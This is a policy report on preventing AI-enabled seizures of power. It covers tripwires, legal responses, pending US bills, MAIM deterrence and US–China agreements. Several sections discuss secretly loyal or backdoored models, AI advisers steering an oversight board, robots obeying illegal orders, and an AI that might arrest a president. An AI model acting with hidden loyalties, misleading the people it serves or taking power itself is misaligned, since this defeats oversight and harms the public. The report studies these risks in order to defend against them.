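OpenAI's leaders can stop a training run in under a minute, but nobody could rely on them to do so if they were the ones seizing power. Each response agreed in advance therefore needs a person to carry it out who doesn't answer to the suspect, and a replacement in case the first person turns out to answer to the suspect after all. The table uses American law as an example and starts with the responses that would least harm an innocent suspect.

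| Response | Who carries it out | Legal basis | Speed | If that person is the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of logs and orders | The agency or company that holds them | Statute or a subpoena from Congress | Days, or many months if a court has to enforce it | Auditors or suppliers release their own copies |
| Independent inspection | The Government Accountability Office, or inspectors named in a law | Audit statutes, contract terms | Days to weeks | Inspectors from another branch take over |
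| Wider access to the AI system | The developer | Contract terms or a new statute | Hours, if accounts and machines are ready | A court opens a stored copy |
| Suspended contracts or funding | Contracting officers, the Treasury | Stop-work clauses, spending laws | A day, if the law already exists | Authority to pay lapses unless Congress renews it |
| Withdrawal of service or labour | Suppliers, their employees | Contract terms, the right to resign | Hours to days | Other suppliers and staff refuse to step in |
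| Court order | A judge | Constitution and statutes | Hours for a temporary order | Another court hears the case |
| Forced separation of control | A court or the legislature | Competition law or a new statute | Months to years | States or another branch bring the case |

A response that does little harm can still be irreversible. A government that suspends payments can make them later with interest, but nobody can recall a published document or a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A response that widens access to a model should therefore use supervised accounts, at least at first.

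Cutting off money is more reliable if officials need permission to pay than if they need an order to stop. American officials commit a crime if they knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided, so a lapse in funding gives a Treasury clerk a personal reason to refuse. The threat of prosecution is a limited deterrent, because prosecutors answer to the president, who can also pardon anyone who pays. Stop-work orders are faster, but executive officials issue them, so they can help a president act against a company but can't help Congress act against a president.

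Courts have a similar weakness. A federal judge can issue a temporary order within hours, but the marshals who enforce it belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. Separating control takes longest. The government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the company split up in 1984. Control of atomic energy moved much faster, passing from the army to a civilian commission five months after President Truman signed the law in August 1946. A president who wanted to keep control would have vetoed that law, and Congress would then have needed two thirds of both houses to override the veto. Legislators who might need such a law should pass it while the president still has no reason to object.

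### Automatic and discretionary responses

Chatham House wants governments to prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically when an AI crisis meets pre-defined conditions, with judicial limits and strict transparency. These would include powers to demand data quickly and to restrict operations temporarily. The proposal is hard to apply to a seizure of power, because the government that holds the emergency powers may be the one attempting it.

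An automatic response prevents officials from stalling, as the State Department did over Egypt, but it also prevents them from holding back when an alarm has an innocent explanation. Suppose, using invented figures, that 25 percent of alarms are real, L is 100 and e is 0.5, and that officials given a choice respond to 60 percent of real alarms and 20 percent of false ones. An automatic response then gains 12.5 − C per alarm on average, while giving officials the choice gains 7.5 − 0.3C. The automatic response is better if C is below about 7. Disclosure, inspection and a short stop on payments could therefore start automatically, but somebody should decide whether to break up a company.

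Drafters also have to decide what happens if whoever is responsible for deciding on a response does nothing. A mild response should continue by default, so that a captured committee can't end it by failing to meet. A severe one should expire unless it is actively renewed. Automatic rules can also be triggered by forged evidence. For example, a company could fake logs to get a competitor's contracts frozen, so even an automatic rule needs someone to authenticate the evidence.

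### AI systems and people who refuse

An AI system that refuses unlawful orders would respond faster than any court, because it could refuse as soon as the order arrived. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Developers would not have to translate statutes into code, since current systems can read ordinary legal language.

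Forethought lists several open questions, including which laws the systems should follow, how they should judge whether an action would probably break one, and where the requirement should apply. A narrower rule would only forbid them to help undermine the constitutional order, but whether an action does so is also hard to assess. The rule must also specify which instructions take priority. In one of Forethought's scenarios, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, and the robots obey some illegal orders. Even a well-designed system would fail if a leader changed the law before giving the order.

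A tripwire could relieve the system of having to make some of these judgments itself. If independent inspectors signed a notice that an official had crossed a line, the system could refuse that official's orders for armed operations at home until the inspectors withdrew the notice. The notice should not affect defence against foreign attack, because an enemy who forged one could otherwise disarm the country. The system should do no more than refuse and report. If it could arrest a president it judged to be plotting a coup, whoever trained it could use it to stage one.

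Individuals can make similar promises. Forethought proposes that AI researchers draw red lines around certain uses of their work and enforce them with boycotts, pledging individually to avoid trouble with competition law. Its model is the Federation of American Scientists, which was founded in 1945 by contributors to the wartime atomic bomb project and supported civilian control of atomic energy. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Because the statement is a request to a government, it leaves open what the signatories would do if a chief executive or a president crossed a line.

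Employees can force a company to back down, but they won't necessarily use that power to support oversight. When OpenAI's board, which was supposed to oversee the chief executive, dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. An employee pledge should therefore name the acts that would trigger it, such as building a secret loyalty into a model, so that signatories don't have to choose between a popular leader and an unpopular board. It should also cover several companies, because OpenAI was ready to supply the Pentagon when Anthropic refused. Researchers have the most leverage now, before AI systems can do most of their work.

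### A government project with divided control

Forethought expects that if a government runs its own frontier AI project, officials will design it in a crisis and favour whatever plan already exists. So it wants someone to prepare a plan that divides power, with a board representing several interests, oversight that works for classified programmes, outside audits and an expiry date. Guaranteeing access for other developers would keep one company from controlling every part of the project.

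Chatham House's precedent for drafting early is an American-led amendment to limit hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, which was ready years before governments agreed on it in Kigali in 2016. Chatham House recommends that plans drafted in advance have a fixed core and optional modules to fit the crisis. In an AI project, the division of control has to be part of the core, or a leader could adopt the project and leave out the board. Seats on the board aren't enough to divide control, because whoever supplies the board's AI advisers can steer it, as Apex did in Hadshar's scenario.

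A ready-made plan for a single national AI project could also make centralisation more likely, and Forethought advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks. Legislators could enact the conditions without authorising the project, by forbidding spending on any such project that lacks an independent board, several suppliers and access for parliament's own experts.

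### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals for frontier AI that members of Congress were considering in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and one, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft.

| Bill | What it would let the government do | Use against a seizure | Use in a seizure |
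|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Have licensed outside organisations evaluate models, and block dangerous ones | Stop a company's leaders from using a dangerous model | Suspend the models of a company that resists the president |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Refuse permission to release an advanced model | Keep a suspect model off the market | Delay licences for critics and grant them to allies |
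| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Place government evaluators inside companies, set safety standards and limit the growth of capabilities | Detect an internal system that outsiders can't see | Learn about the best systems before anyone else, and hold rivals back |

The emergency power in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how much depends on drafting. The version that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, which Trahan has since revised, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would have to find an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model would have to help with a weapon, evade control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A bloodless coup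 with people in command would probably not qualify. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, so a president who stayed within the letter of the law would be exempt.

The same power could also help a president seize power. An order may apply to particular people or purposes, so a Secretary who found such a risk could cut off a model's other users and leave a favoured agency with exclusive access. A provisional order can last 45 days. The company can demand a hearing, but the Secretary may choose the hearing officer, and courts generally can't intervene until a final order replaces the provisional one. At METR's rate, the length of the tasks a competitor's systems can handle could grow by about a third in those 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time.

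Other provisions would restrain the Secretary. Each order must state what would end it, and the Secretary must lift it once the danger has passed. Congress must receive a copy within three days. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 commentary from the Canary Institute, notes that under the bill no other federal actor, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of catastrophic risk. That would rule out some improvised orders, but presidents can dismiss a Commerce Secretary who won't cooperate. The commentary also notes that nothing obliges the Secretary to act on a warning.

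The SAFE AI Act would do the most against a seizure by a company. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, so outsiders would know more about what a chief executive could use. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. This may be the most useful provision in any of the bills, because secret loyalties are much easier to insert when no human researcher is watching. But most of the measures would not start for 18 months, enough time for METR's time horizon to double five times, although the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

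All three bills place the main powers in a department that answers to the president, so none protects much against an executive coup. A separate House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Giving the power to two departments adds no independence if the president can dismiss both secretaries. The states are a better second safeguard, since none of the three main bills overrides stronger state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". A state could keep inspecting a company after the Commerce Department had stopped, though it would have little power over a federal military programme.

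### Safety as a pretext

A president could use a tripwire as an excuse to seize power. The president might accuse a rival company of plotting, install allies as supervisors, or bring all advanced AI under one command on the grounds that it is too dangerous to leave in private hands. Critics fear that party bans could be abused in the same way to remove opponents, but a president who took control of the country's AI would also be able to use it.

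Leicht's *Locked Down* argues that the United States is drifting towards centralisation without anyone planning it. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that took the model off the market. A later executive order gave the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, a central role in deciding which models are a national security matter, and gave the government early access to them. Leicht expects officials to use that access to delay releases they dislike by taking longer over the tests. Centralised control could also last, because the government could use the best AI to monitor chips and hold back other developers.

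Leicht doesn't think these officials are malicious, and accepts that the security risks are real. An honest official and a plotter would therefore give the same reasons, which makes a pretext hard to recognise. Secrecy makes recognising one even harder. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported that federal agencies were sued in September 2026 amid allegations that the administration could be using its framework for testing AI models to hide manipulation and corruption. Outsiders can't refute these allegations if they don't know how the tests work, though the allegations alone are not evidence of a plot.

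Supervisors are also easy to replace. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the FRONTIER Act's regulator, without Senate confirmation or a fixed term. It also recounts how a departmental memo dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, in the middle of an investigation in January 2025. A memo was enough because no statute had established the board.

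Leicht proposes spreading authority between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside evaluators. Leicht also wants Congress to legislate soon, because laws passed in a crisis tend to give the executive more power, as the PATRIOT Act did after the September 11 attacks in 2001. The administration has already taken a model off the market without such a law, so opponents of new emergency powers may not prevent similar actions by blocking legislation. A statute with time limits could leave a president less freedom than improvising does, provided it closes off other routes to the same action.

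### Do the safeguards work?

Applying rules equally is the best protection against false accusations. A rule should describe a capability or a position of control, and it should cover the government's own systems, which the July version of the FRONTIER Act covers only in part. A rule can be worded to apply to everyone and still fit only one company. To check for this before voting, legislators could ask for a list of everyone who would have triggered the rule in the past two years.

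Requiring several bodies to approve a response makes misuse harder, but it also makes a response to a real seizure attempt less likely. Suppose each body has a 20 percent chance of approving a response to a false accusation and an 80 percent chance of approving a response to a real attempt. The table assumes that the bodies decide independently.

| Approval needed | False accusation succeeds | Real attempt gets a response |
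|---|---|---|
| One named body | 20% | 80% |
| Any one of three | 49% | 99% |
| Two of three | 10% | 90% |
| All three | 0.8% | 51% |

Requiring two of three bodies to agree is better in both respects than relying on one. The advantage disappears if the same party controls all three, because they would then make the same decision.

Expiry dates on these responses limit the damage from a false accusation, but they do little if one official can keep postponing them. Ackerman's proposal would make each renewal harder by requiring a larger majority than the last. Expiry can also help a plotter, who may only have to wait for the response to end, so inspections should continue as long as the warning sign persists.

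Appeals have to be heard early, because a company that waits 45 days for a judge may lose its customers and its lead even if it wins. Judges could hear the case within a few days while a mild response stays in force. Compensation would make innocent companies more willing to accept the rule, but it only moves the loss to taxpayers and does little to restrain a president spending public money. Penalties for knowingly false accusations would restrain officials more, provided the penalties did not also frighten honest inspectors.

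A stated rule for when a response must end stops officials from inventing new reasons to continue it. The FRONTIER Act's requirement that each order state what would end it is a good model. These safeguards do little against a president who centralises AI without accusing anyone, because there may be nobody targeted who could appeal. A tripwire for that danger has to measure who can use the technology.

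### An illustration: a government with sole use of a frontier system

The example tripwire below uses invented figures and is for a country with a president, an elected parliament and an independent supreme court.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How many organisations outside the executive can use an AI system about as good as the government's best, meaning one that solves at least 80 percent as many tasks in a secret test |
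| Threshold | Fewer than three for 45 days, or any government order that cuts off existing outside users |
| Observers | Three inspectors, with one each from the government, the opposition and the court. They run the test every week and read the usage logs. Refusing them entry for 48 hours counts as crossing the threshold. |
| Decision-maker | Any two inspectors, who sign a public notice |
| Response | Parliament's technical office and the court receive supervised use of the government's system. If anyone blocks this, payments to the project stop and the system accepts no new orders for armed operations at home. |
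| Deadline | One day for access, seven days for the rest |
| Rule for standing down | Four weekly tests in a row find at least three outside organisations, not counting the emergency users. The stop on payments also ends after 60 days unless the court renews it. |

The 45-day limit allows for early government access to new models. Forethought notes that parts of the US government can now get access to a frontier model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, so a two-week limit might be triggered at every major release.

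The response must also work if the president refuses to cooperate. Each week the project deposits an encrypted copy of its best model at two sites run by the court, and any three of five key-holders can decrypt it. Permission for domestic armed operations expires every seven days unless two inspectors renew it, so a president cannot extend it by arresting the inspectors. The same threshold applies to a company with sole use of a frontier system. Anyone affected can appeal to the court, which must rule within five days, and the state pays interest on any money it wrongly withholds.

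A false alarm might begin when a developer gives its new system to the government first because the system is unusually good at hacking. Preparing a safe public version takes longer than expected, and a competitor withdraws its own model because of a fault. The number of outside organisations with a comparable system falls from four to one and stays there for 45 days. The government's inspector objects, but the other two sign the notice, and parliament's experts get access the next day. The government appeals because more users mean a greater risk of theft. The court orders tighter security but leaves the access in place. Nobody blocks the access, so payments continue and the armed forces notice no change. Both companies release their models three weeks later, and the response ends after four successful tests. It takes some staff time and creates a small risk of theft, but it doesn't require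 anyone to accuse the president of anything.

In a real attempt, the president announces that foreign spies have infiltrated the developer and orders it to cut off everyone except the president's office. That order crosses the threshold, so the inspectors don't have to wait 45 days or disprove the spy story. Two of them sign that evening. The next morning, soldiers occupy one of the court's sites and police detain two key-holders, but the other three unlock the copy at the second site. Parliament and the court can now use a system as good as the president's to examine the president's orders and plan their resistance. By the seventh day, permission for armed operations at home has expired, and the president's robots stop accepting new orders.

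This leaves the president up to seven days in which the robots still obey, and a coup can succeed in one day. An order that cuts off existing users is much more suspicious than a slow fall in their number, so the drafters could make permission expire within hours of such an order. The tripwire would also fail if the president had built a better system outside the inspected project or altered the robots to ignore the expiry. If the stored copy were secretly loyal to the president, it might mislead the people it was supposed to help, so parliament should check its advice against a system from another developer.

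Suppose the inspectors have a 90 percent chance of learning of an attempt in time, and the chances are 90 percent that two of them sign, 80 percent that a copy opens and 80 percent that the robots' permission expires as designed. If all four steps are necessary, the response stops about 52 percent of real attempts. Suppose also that a seizure does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, and that there is a 0.5 percent chance that someone uses the emergency access to seize power. The response is then worthwhile if at least about 3 percent of alarms are real. If the permission had only a 40 percent chance of expiring as designed, about 6 percent of alarms would have to be real.

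## Could states hold one another to such limits?

The example tripwire would do little to protect people in other countries. A president, parliament and court could share the country's best AI system and agree to use it to dominate every rival state. Each step might be legal, and the inspectors would answer only to citizens who might gain from that dominance. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) question whether American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

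Foreign governments also have reason to worry about a seizure of power inside a leading AI state. A ruler who no longer faces courts or elections can more easily break the country's promises to other states. Once the regime is entrenched, foreign force may be the only way to remove it, as it was with Nazi Germany. But some governments might prefer a dictator they can bargain with. Suspension from a regional organisation, a common penalty for a coup, would barely hurt a country that led the world in AI, so an effective response might have to target the AI project itself.

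### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states deter a bid for AI dominance in this way. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. They mainly want to prevent a "strategic monopoly", in which one state could overcome even its rivals' nuclear weapons and decide their fate. The proposal has four steps:

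1. Rivals find out what a project is doing, through spying and, if they can negotiate it, inspection.
2. They judge whether it threatens their survival. The clearest warning would be AI systems that carry out AI research without people. If that made progress ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.
3. They make it known that they are able and willing to disable such a project.
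4. If the project continues, they respond in stages that both sides know beforehand, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities.

The stages are meant to stop a government from mistaking a limited attack for the start of a war. For the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres built far from cities. They also want states to agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972. They argue that fortification would be impractical anyway, because an underground site would take three to five times as long to build and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

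MAIM has the indicator, observers and response of a tripwire, but it lacks a precise threshold, and each rival decides for itself when another has crossed the line. Its supporters think this deterrence already exists by default. It hasn't visibly slowed AI development, though they could answer that nobody has yet come close enough to a monopoly to provoke an attack.

### Unclear lines and hidden projects

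Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining thresholds among the "wicked problems", which have no clean technical solution. AI already does a growing share of AI research, so there may be no particular day when it takes over that work. Even Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which tests would settle whether its own models had done so, and a foreign intelligence agency would have far less access to them.

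A rival state might also attack a company's project because it wrongly believes that the government controls it. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

Letting each rival decide alone whether to act makes action on a false alarm more likely. Suppose four rivals each have an independent 5 percent chance per year of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance. At least one would make that mistake in about 19 percent of years. If two had to agree before anyone acted, they could act on a mistake in only about 1.4 percent of years, but no authority could make them wait for each other.

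An uncertain line might still deter a cautious government, which would stay well below any level that could provoke an attack. It is less likely to deter a leader who is already seizing power and could face prison after backing down. Covert sabotage may not deter anyone, because a government that mistakes the damage for an accident will start again.

A state could also hide its project or spread it across many sites. If rivals had a 70 percent chance of finding each of ten sites, they would miss three on average. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that satellites can easily spot undeclared data centres, and that training the largest models takes a great many chips. But they accept that AI development may eventually need less computing power or fewer large sites. Destroying machines also doesn't delete copies of a model stored elsewhere.

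An attack can also make a later project harder to find. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concludes that the attack pushed Iraq into a secret and more determined effort to build a nuclear weapon. A government that feared attacks on its AI might move the work into one classified military project with a small, loyal staff, which would make a seizure of power at home easier.

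### The pressure to strike early

A state that expects a rival's project to become harder to stop has a reason to attack before the evidence is clear. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples from the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so leaders can resist this pressure, but it would be stronger if they had less time to act.

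The earlier rule for weighing false alarms shows why. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival thinks a project has a 20 percent chance of leading to the rival's domination, which it counts as a loss of 100. Attacking now would have an 80 percent chance of stopping the project. It would also have a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that the rival considers as bad as domination, so the risk of war adds an expected loss of 10.

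| Choice | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| Attack now | 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 6 |
| Wait for certainty, when an attack would work 30 percent of the time | 0.2 × (0.3 × 100 − 10) = 4 |
| Wait for certainty, when an attack would work 60 percent of the time | 0.2 × (0.6 × 100 − 10) = 10 |

In the first case the rival attacks, even though four out of five such projects would never have led to its domination. It should wait only if an attack would still work at least 40 percent of the time once the evidence was certain. Inspections and slower development could therefore prevent a war by keeping a later attack viable, even if they revealed nothing new at first. The result also depends heavily on how bad the rival thinks a nuclear war would be. If it thought such a war three times as bad as domination, attacking now would have an expected benefit of −14.

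### Could AI overcome nuclear retaliation?

The case for an early attack is much weaker if nuclear weapons would still protect the country that fell behind. To gain a strategic monopoly, a state would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a level it could accept. Patell and Guest think it's not at all clear this will be possible, and cite several analysts who doubt it.

Suppose a country has 300 nuclear warheads. An AI-designed system that stopped 99 percent of them would still let three through. If failures were independent, the system would need about a 99.8 percent chance of stopping each warhead to have even a 50 percent chance of stopping them all. Nobody could test such a system fully before relying on it, and the country could build more warheads.

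Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might locate the submarines and mobile missile launchers that states rely on to survive a first strike, or make missile defence far more effective. Even without such a breakthrough, a state might gain what they call "subnuclear dominance", the power to subdue rivals in other ways while those rivals' nuclear weapons still worked.

Patell and Guest's stronger reply is that fear can cause a war even if the danger isn't real. A government that believes its survival is at stake may accept a risk of nuclear war to stop a project that could never have produced a monopoly. They also note that researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

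### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

Patell and Guest propose that the United States try to reduce this fear by showing that it would not threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made it able to. Such a promise faces two difficulties:

- A penalty that would hurt the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made it much richer and stronger. An aggressive government could therefore act restrained until it had the advantage.
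- The leaders who make the promise may change their minds or lose office, and the prospect of overwhelming power may itself make them more aggressive.

A seizure of power would be an extreme case of the second difficulty, since it could replace a restrained government overnight. States therefore have an interest in one another's domestic tripwires. Patell and Guest's options include changes to war powers and to how the US government uses AI internally, both of which could also restrain a president at home.

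The most reliable promise would remove the option to break it, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast. Patell and Guest call such a measure a "foreclosure guarantee", but the most effective versions they describe depend on technology that does not exist yet. They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, though rivals would need a way to check those rules.

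Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack. A rival might doubt that an overwhelming AI advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that it would use one to destroy the rival's independence. If the rival put these probabilities at 60, 60 and 50 percent, each assuming the one before, it would see an 18 percent chance of domination. In the earlier example, attacking immediately is better for the rival than doing nothing only if that chance exceeds 12.5 percent. Reducing the last probability to 30 percent would lower the chance of domination to about 11 percent, which is below that threshold.

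### Inspection, notice and shared access

States could also negotiate limits on AI development and ways to check them. Agreements and proposals from the nuclear age offer rough models.

| Measure | What a rival gains | Main weakness | Nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Evidence that a site is keeping to the limit | Inspectors may learn secrets, and can visit only sites they know about | On-site checks under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
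| Advance notice | Time to ask questions before a large training run | A state that plans to cheat can stay silent | A 1988 agreement to announce long-range missile launches at least 24 hours ahead |
| Shared access | Use of a system about as good as the leader's | The supplier can cut it off, and the user can misuse it | The 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected |

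Advance notice looks like the easiest place to start. It reveals few secrets, and states would only have to establish whether a project was announced, rather than agree on how dangerous it is. An unannounced project would justify an inspection even if it proved harmless. Shared access would do the most to prevent a monopoly, but a government is unlikely to give a rival a system that could design weapons. It could first share access for narrower uses, such as medical research, though this would do little to close a military gap.

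Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could carry out inspections and report only whether a site complied, so that no human inspector would see the site's secrets. Both sides would then have to trust the AI inspector, which might be secretly loyal to the state that built it. Each side could examine it first, and they could run it on machines that neither controlled alone.

Negotiated limits can also end. The 1972 treaty on missile defence let either side leave with six months' notice, and the United States left in 2002. Six months is a long time at the current pace of AI progress. A treaty could allow extra inspections during the notice period, but it would still need a penalty for refusing them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will break any such treaty without a threat of force behind it. Limits on chip sales could be tried before force, since they would carry less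 risk of war.

### What the United States and China have agreed

After Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, both governments published texts about AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) announces a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

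Neither passage sets a limit on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could still help prevent a mistaken attack, for instance by letting one government quickly explain that a failure at a data centre was an accident.

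The evidence for the next agreement is weaker. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention an agreement on military AI. It reports a broader statement, by Xi alone, that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control.

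Broader international rules seem further away. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump used the same visit to oppose global regulation of AI.

### The Manchester Compact and the call for red lines

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" that year. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims: people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check developers, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors". These are still proposals, and Britain's AI Security Institute has yet to publish the standards meant to accompany them. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026)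 argues that the effort needs the support of the United States and China.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable limits with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline, because Trump opposes global rules and Britain is aiming for 2027. The call also leaves negotiators to decide the limits and the penalties for crossing them.

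### Do any of these cover governments that seize power?

None of these texts or proposals bars a government from using AI to seize power over its own people. Neither the American rules on autonomous weapons nor the rule Bessent described would stop a president who personally ordered robots to surround parliament. The incident channel connects governments, so a foreign warning sent through it about a president's plot would reach that president's own administration. A foreign government that wanted to help would also have to warn the legislature or the public.

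The British proposal comes closest to the problem in its references to keeping AI from bad actors. But its independent experts would check developers, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants elected governments to shape AI's future, which gives no protection against an executive coup by an elected leader. The red-lines campaign lists "systematic human rights violations" among the dangers of AI, which could cover some of what such a leader might do, but not necessarily a quiet takeover of the courts or the army.

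Governments are unlikely to fill this gap by judging one another's constitutions. The September texts promise a relationship based on respect, which China's foreign minister said includes respecting each country's choice of social system (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). Authoritarian members of the G20 would hardly accept a rule that made the loss of free elections grounds for foreign action.

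States might accept rules about the technology itself. Any government that buys military AI from abroad has reason to fear that the AI is secretly loyal to the supplier or the supplier's country, so even authoritarian governments might support shared tests for such loyalties. A parliament could then use the same tests on its own army's robots, if its government gave the testers access.
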